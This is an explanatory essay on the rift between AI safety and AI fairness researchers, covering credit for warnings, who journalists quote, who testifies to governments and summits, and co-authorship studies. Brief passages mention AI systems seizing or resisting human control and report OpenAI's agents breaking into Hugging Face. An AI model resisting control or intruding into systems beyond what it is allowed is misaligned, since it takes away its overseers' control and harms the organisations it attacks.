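Whether Merton's idea applies depends on which of Hinton's warnings is meant. Hinton warned about lost jobs and people misusing AI, but critics had been raising harms of this sort for years, and reporters who treated them as his discovery gave him too much credit. The main news, though, was his fear that machines would take control. Gebru thinks that fear is mistaken, so Hinton can't have taken credit for it from her. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had voiced it years earlier, has a better claim to have lost credit to Hinton.

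Coxon's resignation suggests that fame is not the full explanation. Gizmodo wrote that he went from "obscure AI researcher" to notable critic overnight, and he had a Wikipedia article the day after his first posts. He had two famous employers, and his colleagues' support helped, but Gebru also had a famous employer and thousands of supporters in 2020.

Gebru is now famous enough to benefit from the Matthew effect herself. Time called her a "torchbearer" for responsible AI and described *Stochastic Parrots* as one of the most influential recent papers on AI ethics. Far fewer people have heard of Angelina McMillan-Major, who co-wrote the paper with her.

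Merton thought the Matthew effect was unfair to individuals but could be useful to science, because a famous name gets an important idea read sooner. Some signers of the pause letter similarly hoped that celebrities would draw attention to it.

### When prejudice lowers a speaker's credibility

The philosopher Miranda Fricker describes a more serious wrong, testimonial injustice, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). It occurs when a prejudice, for example about women or Black people, makes a listener believe a speaker less than the speaker deserves. One of her examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury refuses to believe a Black man who is telling the truth. An honest mistake about someone's reliability doesn't count, because it doesn't come from prejudice.

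Whittaker told Fast Company that the earliest and best-grounded concerns about AI generally came from women, particularly Black women and other women of color, and that it was notable "who seems easy to ignore". Thalen reports in *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out* that Whittaker also wrote on Twitter that she did not dispute that AI poses risks, but was "ceaselessly annoyed by the pattern" in which companies retaliated against women who had warned about it first.

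The best evidence for testimonial injustice in Gebru's case is the standard Google applied to her paper. Jeff Dean faulted it for overlooking other research, while a colleague said the company had never checked his papers for that. Prejudice could explain this double standard, but managers protecting a profitable product would also have looked for an excuse to fault the paper, whoever had written it. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need to know how Google treated an equally inconvenient paper by white men.

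People can also suppress a paper without disbelieving it. Google's managers may have wanted the paper withdrawn because they expected readers to take it seriously. In that case they wronged Gebru by silencing her, but not by giving her too little credibility.

Hinton's remark on CNN is a weak example too, because he said only that Gebru's subject was less serious, not that she was mistaken or unreliable. Whittaker seems to object that listeners believe men like Hinton too readily, and she mocked the attitude that "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true". Fricker is mainly concerned with speakers who are believed too little. The case better fits the philosopher José Medina's argument that believing one person too much can wrong another, because listeners judge speakers against each other.

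### Who counts as an expert

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary work" in 1983 for the way scientists draw a line between real science and everything else, often to win authority or money. One of his examples is John Tyndall, a physicist in Victorian Britain. Tyndall drew the line differently depending on his opponent, describing science as practical and based on facts when he argued with clergymen, and as theoretical and pure when he wanted to distinguish scientists from engineers. Both descriptions had some truth in them.

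People on every side of the AI dispute do this. In May 2023 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell suggested on Twitter asking cognitive scientists, instead of AI researchers, when machines would become smarter than humans. Hinton replied, "I am a cognitive scientist." Two days earlier, when CNN asked him what regulation should look like, he had said he was no expert on regulation and was "just a scientist".

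The Center for AI Safety also divided the signers of the extinction statement, labeling each an "AI scientist" or an "other notable figure". It labeled fifteen of the first twenty as AI scientists, including the chief executives Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, but not Sam Altman. These labels make the list look more like a judgment by specialists.

Critics of the warnings try to exclude some people from the debate. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Insiders do have money and friendships at stake, but a general rule against listening to them would also have excluded Gebru and Mitchell in 2020, when they worked at Google and wrote about a kind of product it was building.

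In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, defended Coxon against false stories about his career. He accepted that Coxon was in a position to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking, but thought some of his other claims were speculative or outside his expertise. He complained that the media too rarely make this distinction.

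Marcus's approach also works for other speakers. Someone who trains language models knows a good deal about what the models can do, but may know little about law, power grids or how societies recover from disasters. A scholar of discrimination may know far more about how institutions misuse software, but be no better able to judge whether a future system could resist control. Nobody is an expert on human extinction by AI, and forecasting it requires knowledge from all these fields.

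### Other explanations for the difference

Gebru and Hinton differed in too many ways for their case to show how much prejudice mattered. For example, Hinton warned about the possible end of humanity, which would be bigger news than Gebru's warning about biased language models even if the same person had given both.

Yoshua Bengio's experience suggests that the subject of a warning affected how much attention it received. O'Brien notes that Bengio had voiced concerns for years about lost jobs, automated weapons and biased data. He shared a Turing Award with Hinton, yet these warnings never made him as prominent outside his field as his later ones about extinction did. Public interest in AI was also growing during those years, so his case doesn't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of timing.

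Timing helped Hinton. In December 2020 few people outside the field had used a large language model. By May 2023 millions had talked to ChatGPT. Alondra Nelson, who had recently left the White House science office, had told a reporter in April that "AI is no longer abstract", and in the week Hinton spoke out the White House called in the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss the risks.

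The way Hinton and Gebru left Google also affected how credible they seemed. Hinton praised the company and doubted the value of his own life's work, which is unusual and made him seem impartial. Gebru was in a public fight with her employer, and readers often discount what either side says in such a fight. She was in that position partly because of how Google treated her, since she had not chosen to leave that day.

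Hinton's greater fame is harder to separate from prejudice. Reporters had good reason to listen to a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, but only three women had received it by 2023. If women and Black researchers have had less chance to become famous, a reporter who calls the most famous person perpetuates that unfairness even if the reporter isn't prejudiced.

A researcher could measure the effect of the speaker's identity directly by showing people the same warning under different names and photographs. This experiment would provide better evidence about prejudice than comparing Gebru and Hinton.

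### Whether it matters who gives a warning

The simplest reply to the charge that a narrow group speaks for everyone is that an argument doesn't fail because of who makes it. Anyone can examine Hinton's reasoning about why capable systems would seek control, and it would be just as good or bad if Gebru had written it.

Researchers' standing evidently doesn't determine what they fear, since even those with similar backgrounds disagree. Sutton, who told people not to resist succession, shared a Turing Award with Andrew Barto for their joint work, but Barto signed the extinction statement.

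This reply is weaker for the extinction statement and Hinton's 10% estimate, which come without reasoning to examine and so rely on the judgment of the people behind them. Readers who have to trust that judgment can reasonably ask what those people are likely to notice or miss, and whether a hundred signers reached their views independently or persuaded one another.

A narrow group can also leave some questions unasked. In the Gender Shades study, two Black women thought to check how well face software worked on darker-skinned women. A wider range of researchers makes it more likely that someone will look for a given problem. This is a good argument for inviting more people into work on extreme risks, whether those risks turn out to be large or small.

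### How many people share the worry

Surveys show that the worry extends well beyond billionaires and the famous signers. Over half of the researchers in the 2024 survey that Scott Alexander cites thought the chance of a permanent catastrophe was at least 10%, and most of them are unknown to the public. Most Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026 were worried too.

The two surveys measured different things, though. The researchers estimated the probability of a specific catastrophe, while the Americans were worried about "serious harm", which could mean fraud, unemployment or extinction. The Americans' answers also don't show what people in other countries think.

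The survey of researchers also can't show that the field is diverse or resembles the public, even if it shows that a view is common among researchers. It drew on people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, and Gebru had found very few Black people at the largest of these in 2016.

People can share a worry without ranking it first. The participants in Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's experiments, for example, considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. They didn't necessarily side with the fairness researchers, because someone can prioritize a less likely danger if it would be much worse. But warnings that discuss only extinction leave out the harms that most participants expected to see sooner.

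### Whom fairness researchers study

Fairness research also has a narrow base. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined the 416 papers from the first five years of FAccT. Psychologists use "WEIRD" to describe people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries, on whom most psychological research relies. The four researchers, from Indonesia, Cyprus, Iran and Italy, presented their results at the Chicago meeting where the fairness community issued its statement in June 2023.

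The study found 128 papers that used data about people whose country could be identified. In 84% of these, everyone came from Western countries, which have less than 12% of the world's population, and in 63%, everyone came from the United States. Only nine papers relied entirely on people from non-Western countries. At CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, the share of papers that relied entirely on people from Western countries was lower, at 76%.

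Convenience explains some of this. Seventy percent of the papers used only existing datasets, and researchers often reused the same few. Twenty-three papers used data on American incomes, 21 used US criminal records, and 13 used German credit files. When researchers ran their own interviews or surveys, they reached slightly more people outside the West, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

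These figures describe the people in the data, not the people who wrote the papers, so they aren't directly comparable with a count of signers. The authors worked in 20 countries, 65% of them Western, and three-quarters of the papers came from authors in a single country. Studying Americans is also sometimes the right choice. For example, testing whether software treats defendants fairly in a Florida court requires records from Florida.

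The imbalance still affects whose harms get studied. The United States appeared in FAccT papers about eleven times as often as one would expect from its population, and India a fifth as often. A faulty welfare system in India could hurt far more people than one in Michigan and yet be much less likely to be studied.

This evidence doesn't answer the charge against the signers of the extinction statement, since both groups can be narrow. But it does make it harder for fairness researchers to claim that they speak for the people whom AI harms. Septiandri and colleagues recommend that researchers collect more data from underrepresented populations themselves, which takes much longer than reusing the American income dataset.

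## Who is quoted and who is invited

Nobody elected the signers of the extinction statement or the members of FAccT to speak for the people AI affects. In practice, journalists choose whom to quote to the public about AI, and officials choose whom to invite to speak to governments. The available counts better support the complaint that both have favored people who run companies than the belief, held by many fairness researchers, that both have favored people who predict a catastrophe.

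### Whom journalists quote

This second complaint is older than ChatGPT. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* summarizes a 2018 study of the British press, which found that Elon Musk appeared in 12% of articles about AI. The institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* reports that academics made up only about 17% of the sources.

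Newer counts cover more countries and the years since ChatGPT's release. García-García, Chaqués-Bonafont and Fernández-i-Marín (2026), in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Echoes of influence’*, had an AI model list every organization named in 37,954 articles about AI that eight leading newspapers in Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States published between 2018 and 2024. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, counted people instead of organizations in The New York Times' AI coverage from January to March 2024. Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández (2026), in *¿Quién puede hablar sobre inteligencia artificial?*, identified 529 people who were sources in the Spanish newspapers El País and El Mundo in the first half of 2025.

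| What was counted | Business | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles naming at least one such organization (García-García and colleagues) | 88.3% | 50.2% | NGOs 31.5%, trade unions 3.8% |
| People mentioned (Barakat) | 61% | No separate figure | 3.5% |
| People quoted (Barakat) | 67% | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| People used as sources (Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández) | 49.3% | 31.2% | No separate figure |

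A reporter can hardly write about ChatGPT without naming OpenAI, so the first row partly reflects who makes the products. Reporters have more freedom in choosing whom to quote, yet in Barakat's sample the industry's share was higher among people quoted than among mentions. This suggests that reporters weren't just naming companies in the news and then turning to outsiders for comment. But Barakat doesn't give the number of articles, and her sample covers only three months of one newspaper.

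Barakat also noticed that The New York Times tended to call insiders "AI experts" but called a professor at Berkeley an "outside expert". One article named its industry experts but referred to their critics only as civil society groups and academics.

Media attention is concentrated even within the industry. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a report by the media-monitoring firm Carma, analyzed 12,000 articles published in 37 markets during 2025. Sam Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders and Elon Musk received 27%. Dario Amodei, whose company presents itself as the cautious one, received 4%. All three men have warned about AI, so warnings alone don't explain who gets covered. Altman runs the company with the best-known product, and Musk was already famous. Events in 2026 have since made Amodei much more prominent.

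García-García and colleagues also had the model rate the tone of each mention. In The Guardian, The New York Times and The Washington Post, the average tone was slightly negative toward businesses and slightly positive toward academics and NGOs. The Italian and Spanish papers were more favorable to businesses.

### What the counts cannot separate

None of these studies compares safety researchers with fairness researchers. The Center for AI Safety and the Algorithmic Justice League are both nonprofits, so a count of NGOs would group them together. Hinton and Gebru could both be classed as academics or as former Google employees. The counts therefore can't show that reporters prefer people who fear extinction to people who study discrimination, though they do show that both groups are competing for the coverage that doesn't go to companies.

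Two studies of the Italian press show that findings about who is quoted depend on how sources are categorized. Carrer and Chiusi (2026), in *Media representation of AI in Italy*, analyzed 563 articles that four newspapers printed between May and August 2024, while the European Union was adopting its AI Act. They found no voices from the more radical parts of civil society or from people whom AI had harmed. Yet García-García and colleagues found an NGO in 24% of the articles in Corriere della Sera and La Repubblica, two of those four newspapers.

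Both findings can be true, because an article can name a charity that uses AI without quoting anyone who objects to it, and because the larger study covers seven years. Carrer and Chiusi wrote their report for the Hermes Center, a digital rights group that campaigns against facial recognition, so they were looking for people like themselves. Still, they found no victims, which is notable because a reporter who wants to describe a wrongful arrest or a refused benefit can usually find someone it happened to.

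Carrer and Chiusi also give the best support of these studies for the fairness researchers' original complaint. The Italian papers mostly presented AI's risks as future threats, such as machines dominating humanity, and its benefits as real and present, illustrated with the products of Italian start-ups. Claims about the benefits usually came from the products' sellers. In this coverage, talk of distant danger seems to have coexisted easily with enthusiasm for today's AI.

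Newsrooms have some choice about who appears in their coverage. Trade unions appeared in 9.7% of The Guardian's articles about AI but only 2.7% of The Times of London's, although both papers cover the same country and companies.

Fairness researchers have sometimes been the subject of news stories. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists Google's dismissal of Gebru and IBM's exit from facial recognition among the five AI ethics stories that attracted the most attention in 2020. So the press was willing to cover the subject before ChatGPT, at least when a large company was involved.

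### Women as sources

Women made up 27% of the sources in the Spanish newspapers in 2025. An earlier and larger study, *Women who speak about Artificial Intelligence in the Spanish digital press (2017-2021)*, put their share at 24%. The studies used different methods, so this small increase may not be real.

The share of women among sources varied more by an article's subject than by its year. It was 19% in articles about technology itself, 37% in those about health and 40% in those about education. It was slightly above average in articles about AI's threats and risks, at 30%, and below average in those about competition between countries, at 20%. Seven of the 23 people who got a full interview were women.

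Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández point out that women are about 29% of the people in Spanish news generally, so news about AI is only a little more male than the rest. A shortage of women among sources isn't testimonial injustice in itself. A reporter who calls the heads of the five largest AI companies will reach five men without making any judgment about women. But the pattern fits the complaint that the public hears mainly from men about what AI can do, and more often from women about its effects on people.

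### How claims travel to the Senate

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024. The witnesses included some of the most quoted people.

Leach counts ten industry representatives out of 16 participants, but 21 people testified. She also lists two of the ten, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, as academics. Industry's share was therefore somewhat under half. The subcommittee heard from both research communities. Bengio testified with Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei at the second hearing, and Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired in 2021, testified at the sixth.

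Leach's study describes how claims changed as senators repeated them. At the first hearing, Altman said that OpenAI's tools might "one day" help with climate change and cancer, but that current systems could not do this yet. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, included curing cancer in a list of AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's qualification.

Senators did not necessarily follow the advice of the experts they invited to testify. Bengio and Russell had signed the pause letter. At their hearing, Blumenthal acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause, but said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach thinks senators had accepted the industry's view that AI's progress is inevitable. Blumenthal may also simply have judged that a pause lacked the votes.

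Leach's reading is not neutral, since she relies heavily on Emily Bender's view that language models only copy, and she chose the passages herself. But Altman's caveat and Blumenthal's version of the claim are both in the record, so the example doesn't depend on her theory.

Industry's presence in congressional hearings has since grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts five AI-related witnesses in 2017 and 102 in 2025. Industry supplied 37% of the 2025 witnesses, more than any other group, and academia supplied 15%. The report gives industry's earlier share as 13%, but that can't be a share of five people, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

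### The Senate's closed forums

In the autumn of 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young organized nine private "AI Insight Forums" in addition to the Senate's ordinary hearings. The four senators decided whom to invite, and more than 150 people took part.

The first forum, on September 13, attracted the most attention because Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia came. Deborah Raji also attended, as did Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's work on ethical machine learning, and several union and civil rights leaders. The organizers kept out the press and the public, and senators could not question the guests aloud.

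Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected to technology billionaires lobbying Congress behind closed doors. Josh Hawley, a Republican, stayed away and said he saw no reason to ask monopolists for advice. The two senators, who have little else in common, were objecting to the companies' access and the secrecy, not to fears of extinction.

Only one of the nine forums was about "doomsday scenarios". Others covered jobs, elections, privacy and the use of AI in areas such as health care and housing. Even the doomsday session had a mixed guest list, including Malo Bourgon, who runs the institute Eliezer Yudkowsky founded; Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who considers the fear of extinction overblown; and Janet Haven, who argued that the danger lacked evidence.

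Haven's statement shows how a fairness researcher's work could reach Congress. She wrote that lawmakers already had good research to draw on, and cited as evidence the statement that FAccT had issued in Chicago six months earlier. She then asked Congress to require developers to consult the communities that would live with their systems. She wrote that people who talk about aligning AI with human values should ask "whose safety is protected". She also served on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the president.

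The guest lists therefore don't support the idea that the organizers shut out fairness researchers, though the researchers appear to have gained little from attending. In May 2024 the four senators published a "roadmap" that proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defense. For most harms, it encouraged committees to consider legislation. The AI Now Institute and other groups responded with a "shadow report" in which they accused the senators of favoring the industry. People who wanted binding rules against catastrophic risks didn't get them either.

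### Bletchley Park and the letter from outside

The British government had more control over its summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023, because it chose the subject and the guests. About 100 people attended, including ministers from 28 countries, company executives and researchers.

Two days before the AI Safety Summit began, more than 100 civil society groups and experts published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, organized the letter with two digital rights groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories called the summit a missed opportunity and said it had marginalized "the communities and workers most affected by AI" and gave too much attention to remote existential risks. They also objected that the companies building the most advanced systems were helping to shape the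 rules for those systems.

The government's list of participants partly supports the letter. It included the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, but no large union, and almost no one who could speak for workers. Fairness researchers had a few seats through the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research body that studies AI's effects on society) and the Mozilla Foundation. The letter's complaint about exclusion is therefore more convincing for unions and affected communities than for fairness researchers.

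The agenda was a bigger problem for fairness researchers than the guest list, because extreme risks dominated it. A critic invited to a discussion of runaway AI can say that biased welfare software matters more, but the chair will probably return to the announced topic.

Vice President Kamala Harris still voiced their view that week. In a speech at the American embassy in London on November 1, she described an old man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "Is that not existential for him?" In May, Meredith Whittaker had objected in much the same way to Hinton's use of the word "existential."

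### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Later hosts moved the focus away from safety. The February 2025 summit in Paris was called an "Action" summit instead of a "Safety" one, and about 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity because it paid too little attention to the risks of rapid progress, so both communities have now accused a host government of wasting a summit on the other's concerns.

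India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. It was the first in the series held in a developing country. The Indian government organized it around "people, planet and progress" and set up working groups on subjects such as inclusion, education, access to computing power, and safe and trusted AI.

This program addressed part of the complaint that too narrow a range of voices is heard, because it let the government of India, a country of over a billion people, decide which questions came first. But the government's priorities aren't necessarily those of Indians hurt by a faulty welfare system, since the government often runs such systems.

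The companies also remained at the center of the event in its new location. A photograph in ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) shows Altman and Amodei together at the New Delhi summit on February 19. Seven months later, both men addressed the Security Council.

### The Security Council briefing

On September 23, 2026, four people briefed the United Nations Security Council on the dangers of AI. A French official had announced them the day before, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Bengio was to speak first, followed by Altman, and then Amodei and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, by video. France held the council's rotating presidency that month. The presiding country usually proposes the briefers, so France probably chose them, though other members could have objected.

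Each of the four had an obvious qualification. Bengio is co-chair of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. OpenAI's agents had broken into Delangue's company two months earlier, and Altman could explain how that had happened. Amodei had just called for slower development.

Three of the four nevertheless ran or had founded companies that sell AI products or services. At the council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, the two outside briefers were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In September 2025, both outside briefers were academics, Bengio and Yejin Choi of Stanford. The 2026 list shifted clearly toward executives.

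Altman seemed aware of the problem. He told the council that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent".

The announced list of briefers included nobody from a fairness research group, a union, or an organization of people whom AI has harmed. The Security Council's job is international peace and security, which includes military uses of AI but would not normally include biased hiring software. Gebru, among others, has warned about armies relying on unreliable systems. A briefer who had studied such failures would have fitted the subject at least as well as a third executive.

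Bengio's presence also makes it hard to call the meeting a company event, because he has no AI company to protect and he spoke first. The list is still a problem, even if the executives were sincere, because governments seeking advice on restraining an industry heard mostly from that industry.

Executives had another chance to reach heads of state that week, one that few researchers of any kind get. ABC News reported that the White House expected Altman at its state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the day after the briefing. Musk, Zuckerberg and the chief executives of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were also on the guest list.

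### Reviewers of the safety report

Bengio also chairs an international scientific assessment of AI's risks that many governments support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the organizations that commented on it before publication, 30 of them under civil society and 18 under industry. Reviewers can point out what is missing from a report, but they don't decide what goes into it.

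This list is broader than the Security Council's. It includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, several African organizations, and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch group that checks automated decisions for bias. It also includes safety-minded groups such as SaferAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. DAIR, AI Now and Data & Society are not on it. Without the invitations, it is impossible to tell whether they were not invited or chose not to take part.

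The label "civil society" also needs some care. One of the 30 is NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software companies.

### Fellows and advisers

A witness speaks to senators for a few minutes, while a Senate staffer can suggest witnesses, write the questions and comment on draft bills. Congressional offices pay modestly and employ few people with technical training, so many accept fellows paid by an outside organization, typically for about a year.

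In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported on one such program, run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service and funded mainly by Open Philanthropy. Horizon had placed fellows in congressional offices and committees, at federal departments including Defense and Homeland Security, and at think tanks that advise on AI. Critics in his article feared that donors who worry about extinction were quietly steering lawmakers toward that subject and toward rules, such as licenses for advanced models, that could protect the leading companies.

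Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda of its own and did not lobby. Open Philanthropy said that Horizon ran the program independently. Even if both answers are true, a program that attracts applicants from AI safety circles will produce fellows who tend to share some of those circles' concerns, without the funder having to instruct anyone.

On the other hand, the offices wanted the help, and a fellow works for a senator who can ignore the advice. Heinrich had a fellow in his office, for example, and he and his colleagues still devoted most of their forums to other subjects. Bordelon showed that the fellows had access, but to show that they changed policy, someone would have to trace a particular provision back to them.

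Technology companies, like safety donors, were paying for staff. That December Bordelon reported that the American Association for the Advancement of Science was using money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia to place AI fellows in Senate offices. Universities offer short programs for staff. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promised congressional staff three days in August 2026 with Stanford scholars, industry leaders and people from civil society.

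In Britain, one adviser could have more influence than a group of fellows. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups including Anthropic, published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". Two months later the government asked him to lead its new taskforce on the most advanced models. The taskforce grew into the AI Safety Institute. His appointment worried people who disliked his views on extinction and people who disliked his investments.

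Fairness researchers have also advised the government. The sociologist Alondra Nelson ran the White House science office for part of 2022. Two computer scientists from the FAccT community, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Sorelle Friedler, took leave from their universities to work there. They worked in government a year before Politico described the Horizon fellows, and they held more senior positions than the fellows did.

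### Whether safety won and fairness lost

Nelson, Venkatasubramanian, Friedler and their colleagues published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. It sets out five protections: safe and effective systems, no algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and the option of a human alternative. Its timing casts doubt on the simple account that safety researchers captured governments in 2023 and fairness researchers lost their influence.

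The Blueprint had no legal force, but it influenced later federal policy. In March 2024 President Biden's budget office ordered federal agencies to test AI systems that could affect people's rights, check them for discrimination, and stop using any that failed to meet its requirements. Fairness researchers also kept their access to the White House after the extinction statement appeared. Three weeks later, in June 2023, Joy Buolamwini was among the experts who met Biden in San Francisco to discuss AI.

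Fairness researchers and their allies did well in Europe too. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, was mostly about uses such as hiring, credit, welfare and policing. More than 100 civil society groups then campaigned for stronger protection of fundamental rights. The final law requires some users of high-risk systems, including public authorities, to assess their effects on people's rights, although the high-risk rules do not apply yet. Its bans on some kinds of predictive policing and emotion recognition have applied since February 2025.

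Both communities had some influence on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In April 2023 Gebru, Alex Hanna and the leaders of AI Now published a brief urging the EU not to exempt such models, and more than 50 experts and organizations supported it. The Future of Life Institute had also lobbied against an exemption. The two groups were worried about different dangers, but both wanted developers to be responsible for a model before other companies built products on it.

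The safety side's biggest gains came in late 2023, with the Bletchley summit and the new British and American safety institutes. Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered both safety and fairness concerns. For about a year, then, both communities had influence over the same governments.

That ended in the United States in January 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office and issued his own three days later, promising to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. At the Paris summit in February, Vice President JD Vance told the other governments that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

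The clearest evidence that both sides lost is a change in the terms of a government contract. In March 2025 WIRED reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had sent new terms to scientists who worked with its AI Safety Institute. The agency had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

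In Congress, opponents of regulation attacked both kinds of rules together. At a House hearing in September 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, set out ways for Congress to override state laws. His targets included rules on the most advanced models and rules on algorithmic bias, according to Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025). In March 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing with industry witnesses called "Less Hype, More Help". Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* describes it as a deliberate turn away from doomsday scenarios.

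Fairness researchers lost more, however. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the standards agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. The plan also recommended research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and tests of whether advanced models threaten national security. Safety researchers could continue much of their work by calling it security. Fairness researchers could not relabel their work on discrimination in a similar way, because the administration objected to its purpose as well as its name.

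The British government made the same distinction more openly. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Most of the institute's safety work continued under the new name.

Fairness researchers still appear before Congress. According to the notice for the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), Sarah Myers West of AI Now was one of four witnesses at the June 11 hearing. The others came from a technology trade association and two conservative think tanks. The minority party can normally invite a witness, so critics of the industry can expect to testify occasionally whichever party is in power, though usually as the only critic on the panel.

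By then, safety concerns had gained supporters whom neither research community had recruited in 2023. Axios reported that in May 2026 Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release. Trump pays little attention to professors, but he may listen to his allies. Still, the accord he signed that September was voluntary.

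## Why the two communities rarely work together

In 2025 the Trump administration turned against both safety and fairness research, which gave the two communities a common opponent, but they had little shared work to build on. Since 2020 most researchers in each community have written their papers without co-authors from the other, and few have discussed the other's ideas in print.

### Who writes papers with whom

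To map collaboration among AI safety and ethics researchers, Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers presented between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences, including FAccT. They kept papers that matched at least one of 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety or "racial bias" for ethics, and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, only 609 matched both safety and ethics keywords.

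Both keyword lists are broad. The ethics list covers privacy, copyright and disinformation as well as fairness. The safety list includes "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into breaking its rules), so many of the safety authors may never have written about extinction.

Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, the tendency to work with people like oneself. They calculated it as the share of co-author pairs in which both researchers belong to the same community, either safety or fairness. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, homophily was 83.1%.

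The figure for each community alone is lower than the overall 83.1%. In the example, safety researchers have seven ties, and five of them (71%) are with each other. The real figures are 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for fairness researchers, so roughly three in ten of either community's ties are with the other, which is more contact than a reader might infer from the overall figure. The overall figure is higher because it counts a tie between the communities only once, while the same tie lowers both communities' separate figures.

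If two groups of similar size formed ties at random, about half the ties would stay within a group, so 83.1% is high, but the method inflates it. Roytburg and Miller labeled authors by the keywords in their papers, so writing a paper together makes two authors' labels more alike. An author with only safety keywords can't have a co-author with only ethics keywords, because the keywords in their joint paper would count for both of them. Every tie between the communities must therefore involve at least one author who had used keywords from both lists. Although 2,328 authors, 51% of the total, had done so, Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations among people who work exclusively in one field or the other.

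Roytburg and Miller also measured how far apart the communities are, counting a researcher as one step from her co-authors, two steps from their co-authors, and so on. To see what distance chance would produce, they kept every co-authorship tie in place but assigned the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random.

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths between the communities that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
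| Shortest paths between the communities that run through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Pairs from different communities connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The top 1% are the 46 or so people with the most co-authors. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few "brokers" and would collapse without them. But the same people are on more than half the paths even when the field labels are shuffled. Someone who runs a large laboratory has many co-authors and so is on many paths, whatever the two groups are. The links are also no more fragile than chance would predict. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of paths running through the top 5% fell to 50.8%, compared with 47.5% when the labels were shuffled.

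Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their table gives that concentration for authors, which is less strange. They left the mismatch in the version they presented at a conference in 2026.

The five-step figure is better evidence of a gap, since fewer pairs are connected than chance would produce. But only 15.0% of pairs of fairness researchers are connected within five steps, compared with 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each community and 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. Fairness researchers seem to work in many scattered teams, which makes them hard to reach even from other parts of their own field.

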